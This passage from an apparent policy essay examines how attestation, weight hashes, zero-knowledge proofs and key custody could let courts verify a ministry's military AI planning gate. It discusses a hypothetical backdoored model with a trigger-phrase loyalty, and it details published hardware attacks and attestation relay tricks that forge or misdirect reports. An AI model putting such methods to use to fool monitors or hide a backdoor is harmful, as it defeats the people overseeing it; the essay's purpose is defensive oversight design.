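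The public demonstration is evidence about the program's rules but not about any hardware. Pogorelec reports that the broker and the protected software run together in one ordinary Python program, with made-up attestation reports and a placeholder instead of a real key. The standard's 91 tests check the logic of the rules and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU reports. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a run in which the demonstration correctly released the placeholder key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies.

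The erasure rule needs separate proof, because a key may still be in the machine's memory after a Python program records that it has deleted it. The broker will also release the key to approved software even if that software has a function for exporting the weights.

### Models that need many GPUs

Confidential computing now supports several GPUs working together, so the 2025 statement by Schnabl and colleagues that it did not is out of date. *CloakLM* (2026) describes Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips as encrypting the direct links between GPUs in the same protected group. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, after tuning, protected models run almost as fast as unprotected ones.

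The two papers disagree about whether the weights are encrypted in the GPUs' own memory. The Blackwell paper describes them as encrypted, while *CloakLM* says that the chips control access to this memory but leave its contents unencrypted, because decrypting the weights for every calculation would be too slow. *CloakLM* is probably right, since it gives a specific reason. The question matters to an overseer mainly because the ministry's staff can open the server and attach equipment to it.

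Large models may also need more than one server. At two bytes each, 400 billion weights take up 800 gigabytes, and the H100 that Chantasantitam and colleagues used has 94 gigabytes of memory. The ministry would need at least nine of these GPUs, too many for an eight-GPU server. At one byte per weight, five GPUs could hold the model, with little room for anything else.

If the model spans several servers, each one can hash its own part. The manifest then has to list the hash of every part and where it belongs. The servers also need to check one another's reports before exchanging data. Otherwise the ministry could attest seven genuine servers and connect an eighth that alters the results.

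### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

Everything so far relies on the chip manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof removes that dependence. It proves mathematically that a calculation produced a given result, while keeping chosen inputs, such as the weights, secret. The ministry would first publish a commitment, a short value that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It could then prove that the committed model wrote a particular plan, and the judge could check the proof on an ordinary computer.

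Producing the proof takes the most computing resources. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that AI chips are fast because they calculate with short, imprecise numbers, while the proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers. The proof must also account for every intermediate value. Proving one retraining step for a model with 7 billion weights used about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and the work fitted on one GPU only because the prover handled the layers one at a time.

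Proving time has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which can prove responses from a model with 400 billion weights while hiding them. Solberg reports in *Sable* (2026) that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second in batches on one H100. Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary system needs to process the same text. Solberg's own system takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but it does not keep the weights secret, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them.

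A fiftyfold cost is prohibitive for a service that answers millions of questions, but much less so for a ministry that wants to prove a few dozen orders a year. Solberg puts the price of a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. The bigger obstacle is that these systems produce proofs for a whole-number version of the model, which differs slightly from the one people normally run. In Solberg's version, the most likely next token matches the original's in only 86.3% of positions. The ministry would have to use the whole-number version for its real planning, or the proof would be about a different model from the one it used.

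Song's system avoids this by checking random samples of the ordinary calculation, but at its default settings a dishonest operator could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. That may be good enough for catching a company that serves a cheaper model, but changing one word in a military order can send a battalion to a different city. Stricter settings would let fewer replaced tokens pass but cost more.

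None of these proofs would show that an order went through the gate. For now, the ministry would do better to use hardware attestation for all its planning, and perhaps add a mathematical proof for the few most important orders.

### A model with a hidden loyalty

A weights hash can prove that two models are the same, but it doesn't show whether they behave well. The most worrying case is a model trained to secretly serve one person. It might obey the law in ordinary conversations but start helping the minister seize power when it reads a certain phrase. If the ministry registered this model at the outset, every later report would match the registered hash, and the key broker would release the key.

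Testing might not expose behavior that a model shows only in response to a secret phrase. If the phrase is four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possibilities, and a tester who tried a billion a day would need about 27,000 years to try them all. Experts who can examine the weights may find better methods than guessing, but a signed test result covers only the behavior that the test produced.

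The best reply is that fixing a model's identity makes it possible to test that model later. Suppose the ministry has to deposit an encrypted copy of every registered model with the court. If a former engineer reveals the trigger phrase two years later, an expert can try it on the exact model that was running. The ministry can't substitute a cleaned-up version, because its hash would not match the one in the old reports. Investigators could also use reports on each round of retraining to find which dataset introduced the loyalty, and then ask who prepared it. The risk of being discovered gives engineers a reason to refuse to plant such a loyalty.

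The hash is useless for this without the deposit, because nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash. The ministry would also have to keep the prompts, the settings and the software. Even then, the model might not repeat its answer word for word. Solberg notes that ordinary inference can give different results depending on the software and on how the server groups requests. An expert would therefore have to run the model many times and report how often it misbehaved.

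Later testing also helps little if the minister's coup succeeds, because there may be no independent court left to order it. The gate should therefore depend on the model as little as possible. For each request, it should show the legal directorate the unit and destination taken directly from the order, not the model's summary. A disloyal model could still write a dishonest plan, but the director would see that the "change of guard" was sending an armored battalion to the television station.

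## Who holds the keys and decides what counts as approved

A minister may be able to weaken the gate without tampering with anything. If the minister's office decides which software counts as approved, it can approve a new version that needs one signature instead of three, and every attestation report will still match the approved software.

"Holding the keys" to a system like this covers at least five powers, and different organizations could hold them.

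| Power | What its holder could falsify | What its holder could block |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's root key | A report of any software, even for a machine that doesn't exist | New chips, by refusing to certify them |
| Key that signs approved software | The official status of an altered gate | An update, by refusing to sign it |
| Authority over reference values | The list of approved versions | A version's approval, by leaving it off the list |
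| Operation of the verifier | The verdict on a report | The check, by not running it |
| Key that decrypts the weights | Nothing in the report, though the holder could give the model to unapproved software | The model, by withholding the key |

Of these keys, the manufacturer's root key is the most dangerous if held by someone who wants to deceive a court. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can use a chip's key, or certify a new one, could in principle produce valid reports for any measurement without having the chip.

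A stolen software-signing key is less useful for this purpose, because an altered gate's hash still wouldn't match the reference value. This protection disappears if the verifier accepts anything the release office has signed. A busy audit office might prefer that policy because it would never have to update its list of reference values.

A dishonest verifier could call a failed report a pass, but anyone else with the same report could check it again, so the audit office should insist on getting the original reports as well as the verdicts. Google Cloud offers a verifier that collects statements from hardware manufacturers and applies Google's own reference values and policies. Customers can also use open-source tools to get reports directly. SecurityBrief Asia describes a service that adds an outside company's checks to the cloud operator's.

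Whoever holds the key that decrypts the weights has the most direct way to stop the model. Under the Weight Custody Manifest, for example, the model has to stop if the key broker doesn't renew its authorization.

Two of these powers can combine by accident. If the key broker releases the weights only to software on the audit office's list of reference values, the audit office could shut down the planning model by deleting a line from the list, even if the statute gave it only a right to check. The ministry should keep one list for the broker, and the audit office should keep another for the verifier.

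### Why the Pentagon objected to a supplier's limits

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how strongly a government may resist an outsider's power to block its uses of AI. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), drawing on the later appeals ruling, reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department in January to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", which let him exclude it from the department's systems.

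Part of the argument was about what Anthropic could do to a model already in use. The company told the appeals court in April that once the Pentagon deploys Claude, Anthropic loses access to it and has no "kill switch" (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI in three months "will be totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He and Judge Neomi Rao, two of the three judges, also raised the Pentagon's concern that Claude is opaque, which is true of other AI models too.

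On September 25 those two judges ruled for the Pentagon, and the third dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk. A federal court in California had ruled for Anthropic in August on a separate designation, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant the request, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three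 major cases since 2018.

*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, criticizes the California decision for giving too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This is the best version of the government's case, and it doesn't depend on a kill switch. The concern is reasonable, whatever one thinks of how the Pentagon treated Anthropic, because a commander who can't be sure that a supplier will permit an operation has to plan for a refusal.

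### Checking without the power to stop

An overseer can avoid creating that uncertainty, because checking a signature requires only a public key. The audit office needs the manufacturer's public key, a list of reference values and a program to compare those values with the report. None of these would let it approve an order, stop one or change the model.

This arrangement is also easier to secure. Pierson and Robertson (2015), in *Authentication Without Secrets*, argue that keeping information secret is much harder than keeping public information accurate. A spy who steals the key that signs approvals can forge them, but copying everything in the audit office's verifier doesn't give the spy that ability. An attacker could still replace the office's copy of the manufacturer's public key with a false one, but this is easy to detect if the court and the ministry have copies too.

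The audit office could still gain the power to block orders without anyone intending it. If the gate must wait for the office's receipt before releasing a listed order, the office can delay the order by not answering.

Read-only verification answers most of the objection to vendor control. It also helps with Katsas's concern about future models, since the Pentagon could use a weights hash to confirm that it was running the version it had tested. It doesn't make the model less opaque, because the hash can't be used to predict how a model will behave.

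Any officials who object to outside limits on how they use a model would have a weaker case against the gate than against Anthropic's limits, because the gate's limits come from a statute and Anthropic's came from a company's contract. If the statute is valid, an order without the required approvals isn't a "lawful use", so a government that asks only for freedom to use AI lawfully has little ground for refusing to prove that the gate is on. The executive might still argue that the statute exceeds the legislature's constitutional powers, a question that a signature scheme can't settle.

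A more practical objection is that reports can reveal secrets, such as the timing of the ministry's server restarts before an operation. The verifier can't stop anything itself, but a failure reported by mistake could lead a judge to suspend a system that was working properly. That is a good reason to let the ministry see and dispute a failed result quickly.

### What missile monitoring taught about shared trust

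Cold War arms control raised a harder form of the same problem, because each side assumed the other would cheat. In 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the scheme's messages needed digital signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge.

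Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, noticed that the signatures could carry hidden data. ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) explains that if the Soviets had built a suitable method into the signing device, they could have hidden information in the Americans' answers and learned where the missiles were. Ten hidden bits, which can take 1,024 different values, would have been enough to identify a silo. The NSA believed the method worked in theory but would be easy to prevent in practice.

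The ministry could similarly fear that attestation will leak data. Many chips use signature methods that include a random-looking number, and a dishonest manufacturer could hide a few dozen bytes of data in it. The ministry can't tell by reading the number whether it contains hidden data, but it can limit the leak by controlling how many reports leave the building.

Simmons's remedy for ordinary messages was to let the host read them. As Pierson and Robertson describe it, the host decrypts each message and confirms that it contains exactly what the host expected. The monitor still knows the message is genuine because the message contains redundant information the host can't forge. The ministry should likewise be able to read each report before it goes to the audit office. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes a later Sandia design that would also let the host remove sensitive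 parts while the monitor could still trust the rest. That would be useful for a military server whose firmware versions are secret.

*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) describes a more general solution, which links two or more private authentication channels so that each party has to trust only the part it contributed. All the parties would have to cooperate to make an undetectable forgery. No single party could undermine the others' confidence, and an outside arbiter could confirm that the data were authentic.

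If the ministry and the audit office shared one secret key, either could have produced a disputed report, and a court could not tell which one did. Public-key signatures avoid this problem, and Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommends them when many countries have to rely on the same data.

Simmons assumed that the sensor worked, and dealt only with what someone might do to its data afterwards. His method would therefore not help if a chip recorded the wrong measurement.

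### Choosing who holds each power

Each possible holder of the reference values has a different weakness.

| Possible holder | Independence from the ministry | Competence | Security clearance | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive agency | Low | High if it built the gate | Usually in place | High, because the minister may be able to replace its staff |
| AI company | Partial | High for its model, less certain for the gate | Some staff have it | High if the ministry is a large customer |
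| Court-appointed expert | High | Depends on the person | Often a new application | Low during one case, but the expert may want government work later |
| Legislative audit office | High, unless the minister's party controls it | Often needs specialist staff | Some staff have it | Moderate, through its budget and the choice of its head |
| Several jointly | High if different people appoint them | Can combine skills | Each needs it | Lower, but they may disagree |

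In many countries the executive decides who gets security clearance, so a ministry that disliked a particular expert could leave the application unanswered for a year. The statute should set a deadline for decisions and let the judge choose from a pool of people who already have clearance.

Joint control sounds like an obvious solution, but the voting rule makes a large difference. Suppose the ministry, the audit office and a court-appointed expert each have one vote on new reference values, and two votes are enough. The ministry is the party under scrutiny, so the rule has to work even when the ministry wants a false approval. It then needs only one of the other two. If each has an independent 10% chance of giving in, the ministry succeeds with probability:

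1 − 0.9² = 19%

If both outsiders have to agree, the figure is 0.1², or 1%. Their chances may not be independent, since the same governing majority could influence both appointments, but requiring both is still much safer.

Requiring everyone's agreement lets one person block approval, but that matters less here because the reference values don't control the server. If the expert refuses to approve version 8, the ministry can still run it, and the judge will see a mismatch along with the expert's reason. The ministry could ask the judge to overrule an unreasonable refusal.

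The other powers could go to different holders. The ministry should keep the software-signing key, since it has to maintain its own servers. The audit office should run the verifier, and the expert should be able to rerun it. The weights key is harder to assign. An AI company that held it could stop the model, which the Pentagon would clearly not accept. A ministry unit separate from the planning staff is probably the only workable holder, but a minister could order that unit to release the key to unapproved software. Conditional key release would then protect against a rogue engineer much better than against the minister.

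### Approving a new version of the gate

Suppose the ministry finds that version 7 accepts approvals for up to an hour after they expire because it mishandles time zones. Version 8 fixes this.

1. The ministry gives the source code and a list of changes to reviewers at the audit office and to the court's expert. They read every changed line and check that version 8 still meets the approved specification.
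2. The reviewers compile the code on their own computers and compare the hash of their program with the hash of the ministry's.
3. If the hashes match, the ministry signs version 8 for release. The audit office and the expert sign a new reference value and add it to a shared log, together with the hash of the source code and a starting date.
4. The ministry installs version 8 and restarts its servers. The audit office requests new reports.
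5. After a few days, the audit office retires the old reference value, and a server still running version 7 fails the check.

The old value has to stay in the log after the audit office retires it, because a judge examining an order from March needs to know which versions counted as approved then.

Step 2 is difficult because two people who compile the same source code often get slightly different programs. The compiler may include the time or a folder name, for example, and the hashes then differ completely even if nobody has cheated. A reproducible build removes these differences. According to Gloria Z, this means fixing every input, including the compiler, libraries and build scripts, and identifying each by its hash. She notes that full reproducibility is not yet the norm.

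A common alternative is for a trusted service to compile the program and sign a statement identifying the source code it used. If the ministry ran that service, the reviewers would again have to trust the ministry. Reproducible builds are realistic for a small gate, though they remain difficult for the much larger software that runs the model.

The reviewers should also get their compiler from somewhere other than the ministry. A malicious compiler could insert a flaw that doesn't appear in the source code, and everyone who used it would build the same flawed program with the same hash.

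#### An emergency patch

If someone discovers that attackers can take over version 8, the ministry can't wait a week for a review. Gloria Z argues that once a patch for vulnerable firmware exists, servers still running the old version should immediately count as insecure. Applying this rule to the gate leaves a period when version 8 counts as insecure and nobody outside the ministry has reviewed version 9.

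The statute could let the ministry install version 9 at once if it first records the program's hash in the log and deposits the source code with the audit office. This would prevent the ministry from swapping in a more innocent version later. The verifier would report "emergency version, not reviewed" instead of a pass, and the reviewers might have 72 hours to approve or reject it.

A minister planning a coup could declare a software emergency on the night it begins. The procedure should notify the judge automatically and require officials to get the three approvals on paper for any listed order sent before the review ends. Officials could then no longer excuse an unlawful order by saying the gate had allowed it, though the procedure wouldn't physically stop them from sending one. The reviewers could examine every order sent during those 72 hours especially closely.

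### What Apple's public log could offer a secret system

Apple already runs a large system of this kind. Its Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, and the company wanted customers to be able to confirm that its staff couldn't read those requests. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a transparency log of measurements of all code running on the service. A customer's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. Apple publishes the programs within 90 days of adding them to the log, or sooner if the related software updates come out first. It also gives researchers tools for studying the programs and pays rewards for important findings.

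The log makes it risky to build a special version that spies on one customer. The customer's device would reject an unlisted program, and listing it would leave a permanent entry that researchers could investigate.

Mortensen (2025) explains in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that the log uses a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one top hash remains. Changing any entry changes the top hash. In a log of 1,024 entries, the operator can prove that an entry is present by supplying ten other hashes, one for each level of the tree. Someone who saved an earlier top hash can also ask for proof that the current log still contains every entry that the earlier log did.

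A dishonest operator might keep two logs, showing a clean one to the court and the other to the audit office. Each log would be internally consistent, so neither body would notice anything wrong on its own. They can detect this by comparing the logs' top hashes, which takes a few seconds and reveals nothing about the contents.

Apple's arrangement still requires a lot of trust in Apple. In the original design, Apple controls the server chips, signs the software and writes the phone software that does the checking. An outside observer monitors the inspection of new servers, but Mortensen, whose company sells a similar service, notes that poor key generation could still undermine the whole system. Apple also publishes only part of the source code, so outsiders mostly have to examine the compiled programs, which is slower and makes hidden flaws easier to miss. Mortensen contrasts this approach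 with open-source software and reproducible builds.

A ministry couldn't publish everything that Apple publishes, but a classified version could keep the most important parts. The court, the audit office and the ministry could each hold a copy of the log, with the hash, version number, date and signatures for every release. Reviewers with clearance could examine the programs in a secure room. They should see each program before the ministry installs it, because a coup could be over in a night and the 90-day delay would be far too long.

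The gate's source code might not need to be secret. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* cites Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cryptographic system should be secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. Knowing that the gate requires three valid signatures would help an enemy little. The ministry could publish the gate's code and classify only the settings, such as the list of units. Outside researchers would then scrutinize the code for free, and more thoroughly than a few reviewers in a secure room could.

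### Dependence on Intel, AMD and Nvidia

Control of the manufacturer's root key is the only power that neither the ministry nor the audit office can assign. Intel, AMD and Nvidia make most of the hardware described so far, and an overseer has to trust them to protect their keys and not misuse them.

How serious this is depends on the country. All three companies are American. In the United States, the executive branch under scrutiny also regulates the chipmakers and buys from them, so it can put some pressure on them. A minister in a smaller country would have much less influence over Intel, but that country's courts would be relying on a company subject to a foreign government. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable for a treaty to depend only on manufacturers from one country. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) writes that confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial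 models but warns that it was not designed to resist great powers. He suggests doing the most sensitive checks in a neutral data center that both sides oversee.

One defense is to require reports from chips made by independent companies. When Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers in June 2026, it began using Intel processors, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company's checks on any component that could leak user data depend on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. This resembles Simmons's solution because a forger would need help from more than one party. Apple spread only the first of the five powers and kept the others, including sole authority to approve the software.

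However, an Nvidia report on a GPU does not protect against a forged Intel report on the gate. The ministry would need a separate security chip that measured the gate or the software underneath it, and that didn't simply sign whatever the Intel processor sent.

The audit office could also record each chip's public key when the ministry installs the server, and reject reports signed with any other key. If someone later misused the manufacturer's root key to certify a nonexistent chip, the office would reject reports signed with that chip's key. This doesn't help if the manufacturer kept a copy of the real chip's secret. On AMD processors the signing key changes with the firmware version, so the office would have to record a new key after each firmware update.

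Open hardware designs address a different weakness, outsiders' inability to examine how the chips work. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for roots of trust, and Google Cloud reports that it uses both in its own roots of trust. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) reports that Google and Apple have also written an open-source version of the software beneath Private Cloud Compute's virtual machines so that outsiders can inspect it.

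An expert could search an open design for a hidden function that signs false measurements, but it is much harder to confirm that the factory built only the published design. An open design also doesn't determine who certifies the chips. The audit office could certify the chips in the ministry's servers, but it could then forge reports itself, so it would be safer to require the court's signature on each certificate as well. For now, an open security chip would still sit beside an Intel or AMD processor that has a secret design and encrypts the gate's memory.

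## When the hardware's signed report can mislead

The audit office in the invented example can do every check correctly and still accept a false report. If an engineer's laptop holds a copy of the chip's signing key, someone could use it to forge a report with the right nonce, measurements and certificate chain. A report is true only if five assumptions about the hardware hold.

| Assumption | Who could break it | What the audit office might notice |
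|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine | The manufacturer, or someone with its root key | A chip that isn't on the list made at installation |
| The chip's key is secret | Someone who can open the server or, on some chips, an administrator | A broken seal, but nothing in the report |
| The TEE's isolation holds | An administrator who exploits a flaw, or someone with a hardware device | Unexplained restarts, or a failed test command |
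| The firmware is current | An administrator who puts off an update | An old version number in the report |
| The report comes from the machine in use | An administrator who redirects the audit office's requests | A chip or a signing key that doesn't match the one behind real orders |

### What the manufacturers promise

Intel and AMD designed their current server protections mainly for cloud customers, who worry about remote intruders and dishonest staff. Memory encryption also defends against some physical attacks, such as reading the contents of a memory module offline. But *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that the manufacturers exclude active tampering, in which someone attaches a device to a working server.

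Both companies repeated this position when researchers published such an attack in October 2025. Intel left physical attacks of this type "out of scope" in its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it "does not plan to provide mitigations" for the same reason.

This position is defensible for a commercial cloud. Rezabek and colleagues treat the data center as a neutral party because a provider caught attacking its customers would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. The essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer whose company builds on this hardware, quotes a similar view from Dionna Glaze, who worked on Google's attestation before moving to Apple. She rejects the idea that customers can stop trusting the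 host altogether, and describes the technology's purpose as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive."

The ministry owns the building, employs the guards and is the defendant in the lawmakers' suit, so it isn't a neutral party. Gloria Z notes that cameras and locked cages normally deter a rogue data-center employee, but here the cameras belong to the ministry. A government may also have legal power over the manufacturer. The essay points out that the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, each a demand for records that can forbid the recipient from disclosing it. Gloria Z suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that such a letter could be used to obtain the keys of individual chips.

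A physical attack needs helpers whom the judge could question, but it may need only a few. An unsealed server protects well against one administrator working remotely, but much less well against a minister with a few loyal engineers.

### What someone with access to the server can do

The attacks that researchers have published are cheap. They use an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's memory and its motherboard.

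The September 2025 WireTap attack affected servers with Intel's older SGX protection and DDR4 memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, researchers extracted a signing key in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment. They used a forged report to join a test version of Secret Network, which then gave them a secret meant only for its protected machines.

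A month later, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, which extended the attack to newer DDR5 memory. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and its Xeon 6 as affected. According to the essay, the attack takes about 15 minutes. The team forged an Intel TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed verification with Intel's best rating, "UpToDate". SecurityWeek reports that the attack also undermines attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because trust in them starts from a confidential virtual machine.

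The Hacker News (2025) reported that the same research included the theft of a signing key from ordinary cryptographic software, even with one of the hardware's extra defenses switched on. Such a theft could undermine the ministry's gate more than a forged report would. The army's terminals accept orders that carry the gate's signature, so an engineer with a copy of the gate's key could sign an unapproved order and send it directly to them, while every attestation report from the gate would still be true.

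The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research, but a stolen key leaves few traces, and a government that had used the method would be unlikely to disclose it.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a smaller device that makes a server silently lose updates to its memory, so its software keeps using old data. Earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and slowed the memory down, which an inspector might have noticed. The new device runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. It can interfere with protected virtual machines on both Intel and AMD processors, and the researchers used it to forge reports on Intel TDX. The attacker also needs control of the server's software (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026), which a ministry administrator already has.

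The ministry can't fix the underlying weakness with an update. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) traces TEE.fail and a related attack to the processor's memory encryption, which always turns the same data in the same place into the same encrypted result. Changing this requires new hardware, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for that.

### Flaws that need only software

Nobody has to open the server to exploit some other flaws, so a locked cage doesn't help.

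AMD's EPYC 7003 (Milan) processors have an especially awkward flaw. AMD chips' signing keys depend on the firmware version, so a server with old firmware shouldn't be able to sign a report claiming a newer version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret behind those keys using software alone. With that secret, an attacker can forge a report for any firmware version. The audit office then can't rely on the reported version number to check whether the ministry has installed a security fix.

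AMD and the researchers disagree about how much this matters. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the first step as a legacy attack that the company dealt with in 2021. When Shen and Qin reported the second step, AMD replied that an internal expert saw no need for action because an attacker would have to complete the first step beforehand. That answer is adequate if the server's owner wants it to be secure, but the ministry's engineers could put the old firmware back, extract the secret and reinstall the new version. An overseer should not rely on Milan chips for the gate.

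Other AMD flaws appeared later in 2026. *Mior* (2026) shows how a malicious hypervisor can read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, or forge valid reports. *SKYFALL* describes a side-channel attack, in which privileged software recovers data from a protected virtual machine by inferring it from traces the processor leaves while it works. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) attributes memory changes and forged reports only to Mior. Skyfall would still be dangerous if the data it exposed included the gate's signing key.

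Manufacturers can often fix software flaws. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the lowest version number that a report from each affected processor should contain, and the audit office can copy that number into its verifier. But the office has to read the notices carefully, because a fix does not always change the version number. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* offers fixes for a flaw that the company places outside its threat model. On the EPYC 7003 series, the update left the bootloader's version number unchanged, so a verifier that checked only that number could not distinguish a repaired server from a vulnerable one. AMD lists a separate flag for that fix, which the verifier would need to check.

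### A genuine report from the wrong machine

In 2008 the computer scientist Bryan Parno described the "cuckoo attack," which misleads a verifier without forging anything. Malicious software on a user's computer could forward the user's attestation request to another machine under the attacker's control, then pass back that machine's answer. The signature would be genuine, but the user would have checked the wrong computer.

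The ministry could do the same with two servers. Server A runs the approved gate and answers the audit office, while server B runs an altered gate and handles the real orders. Every report would be accurate but would describe only server A. As Rezabek and colleagues put it, current reports certify what code is running but not where.

#### The findings on attested TLS

TLS is the protocol that secures most web connections. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so someone connecting to a server can check that the connection ends inside a TEE running approved software. The audit office might well use attested TLS to connect to the gate.

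Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which the press covered in July 2026, showed that common versions of attested TLS don't guarantee this. In a diversion attack, an attacker steers the connection to a different machine running the same software. In a relay attack, an attacker forwards a genuine server's report but takes over the connection, so the client sends its data to the wrong place. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection, and none prevented relaying.

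*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The vulnerable versions send the report during the handshake, when the two computers first agree on their encryption keys. The report might contain the client's nonce and the server's public key, but no secret that only the two ends of this connection share. An attacker who has obtained the server's private key for the connection can therefore reuse the report. The researchers checked this with ProVerif, a program that searches mathematical models of protocols for possible attacks.

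To fix this, they propose sending the report after the handshake and tying it to the keys that the two sides have just agreed on. Standards bodies and developers have partly followed. The developers of an open-source version archived it on July 22, 2026, and one proposed standard was withdrawn the next day. The company Privasys moved to the post-handshake method in September. At that point, Sardar and colleagues still considered Meta's private AI service and Edgeless Systems' Contrast vulnerable. In an April talk, *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar said that the replacement was still undergoing formal analysis.

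Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* objects to headlines that called the whole technology broken. Anjuna sells confidential computing, but it is right that the researchers broke a way of using reports, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. It is less clear how easily an attacker could get the server's private key. Sakurai argues that stealing the key would require physical access in well-designed versions. Sardar and colleagues reply that keys can also leak through faulty software or poor random numbers, and they cite an AMD flaw that made some processors return insufficiently random values. This dispute hardly matters for the gate, because the ministry has physical access anyway.

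The new method would prove that the audit office was connected to server A, but server B could still be handling the orders. The signature check on the army's terminals is better protection, because the terminals would reject orders from server B, which doesn't have the gate's key. The check works as long as nobody has stolen the key or forged the report that introduced it.

### Sealing, listing and inspecting the machines

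The audit office can restore much of the lost assurance if it is involved before the gate goes into service. An installation might go as follows:

1. The audit office buys ten identical processors without telling the dealer what they are for. It chooses two at random for the gate and sends the others to independent laboratories, which open them and look for alterations.
2. Inspectors check the gate's servers for added parts, especially around the memory.
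3. If the processors allow it, ministry staff reset their attestation identities while the inspectors watch.
4. The audit office reads each chip's permanent identifier from a verified report and signs a certificate for it.
5. The ministry and the audit office lock the servers in a cage that neither can open alone. They add numbered seals and a camera whose recordings go to the court.

The teardown in step 1 tests whether the chips are genuine. If a dishonest supplier altered one processor out of ten, that processor would have a one in five chance of going into the gate instead of to the laboratories. If the supplier altered two, the chance that both would avoid the laboratories falls to one in 45, or about 2%. These figures assume that the laboratories can recognize an alteration, which is difficult when the manufacturer keeps the design secret. Comparing the chips with one another would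 not expose a change made to all of them, and no teardown can show whether someone kept a copy of a key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes research on open chip designs that inspectors could examine without destroying them, but predicts that finished products will take years.

The reset in step 3 guards against forgery with keys stolen earlier. According to the essay, a factory reset on Intel's processors creates a new platform identifier, so a report forged under the old identity no longer matches a current certificate. The essay found no AMD equivalent of Intel's scheme for certifying who owns a machine. An audit office that suspected a key had been stolen from an AMD chip would probably have to replace the chip.

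The certificates in step 4 form an inventory of machines. Sakurai built a tool that checks reports against such an inventory. It works with both Intel's and AMD's protections, and the extra check added about five milliseconds on Intel TDX. The tool uses the chip's permanent identifier instead of its signing key, so the audit office would not have to issue a new certificate after every firmware update. A report from an unlisted machine would fail the check, even if an attacker had forged it with a key stolen from that machine.

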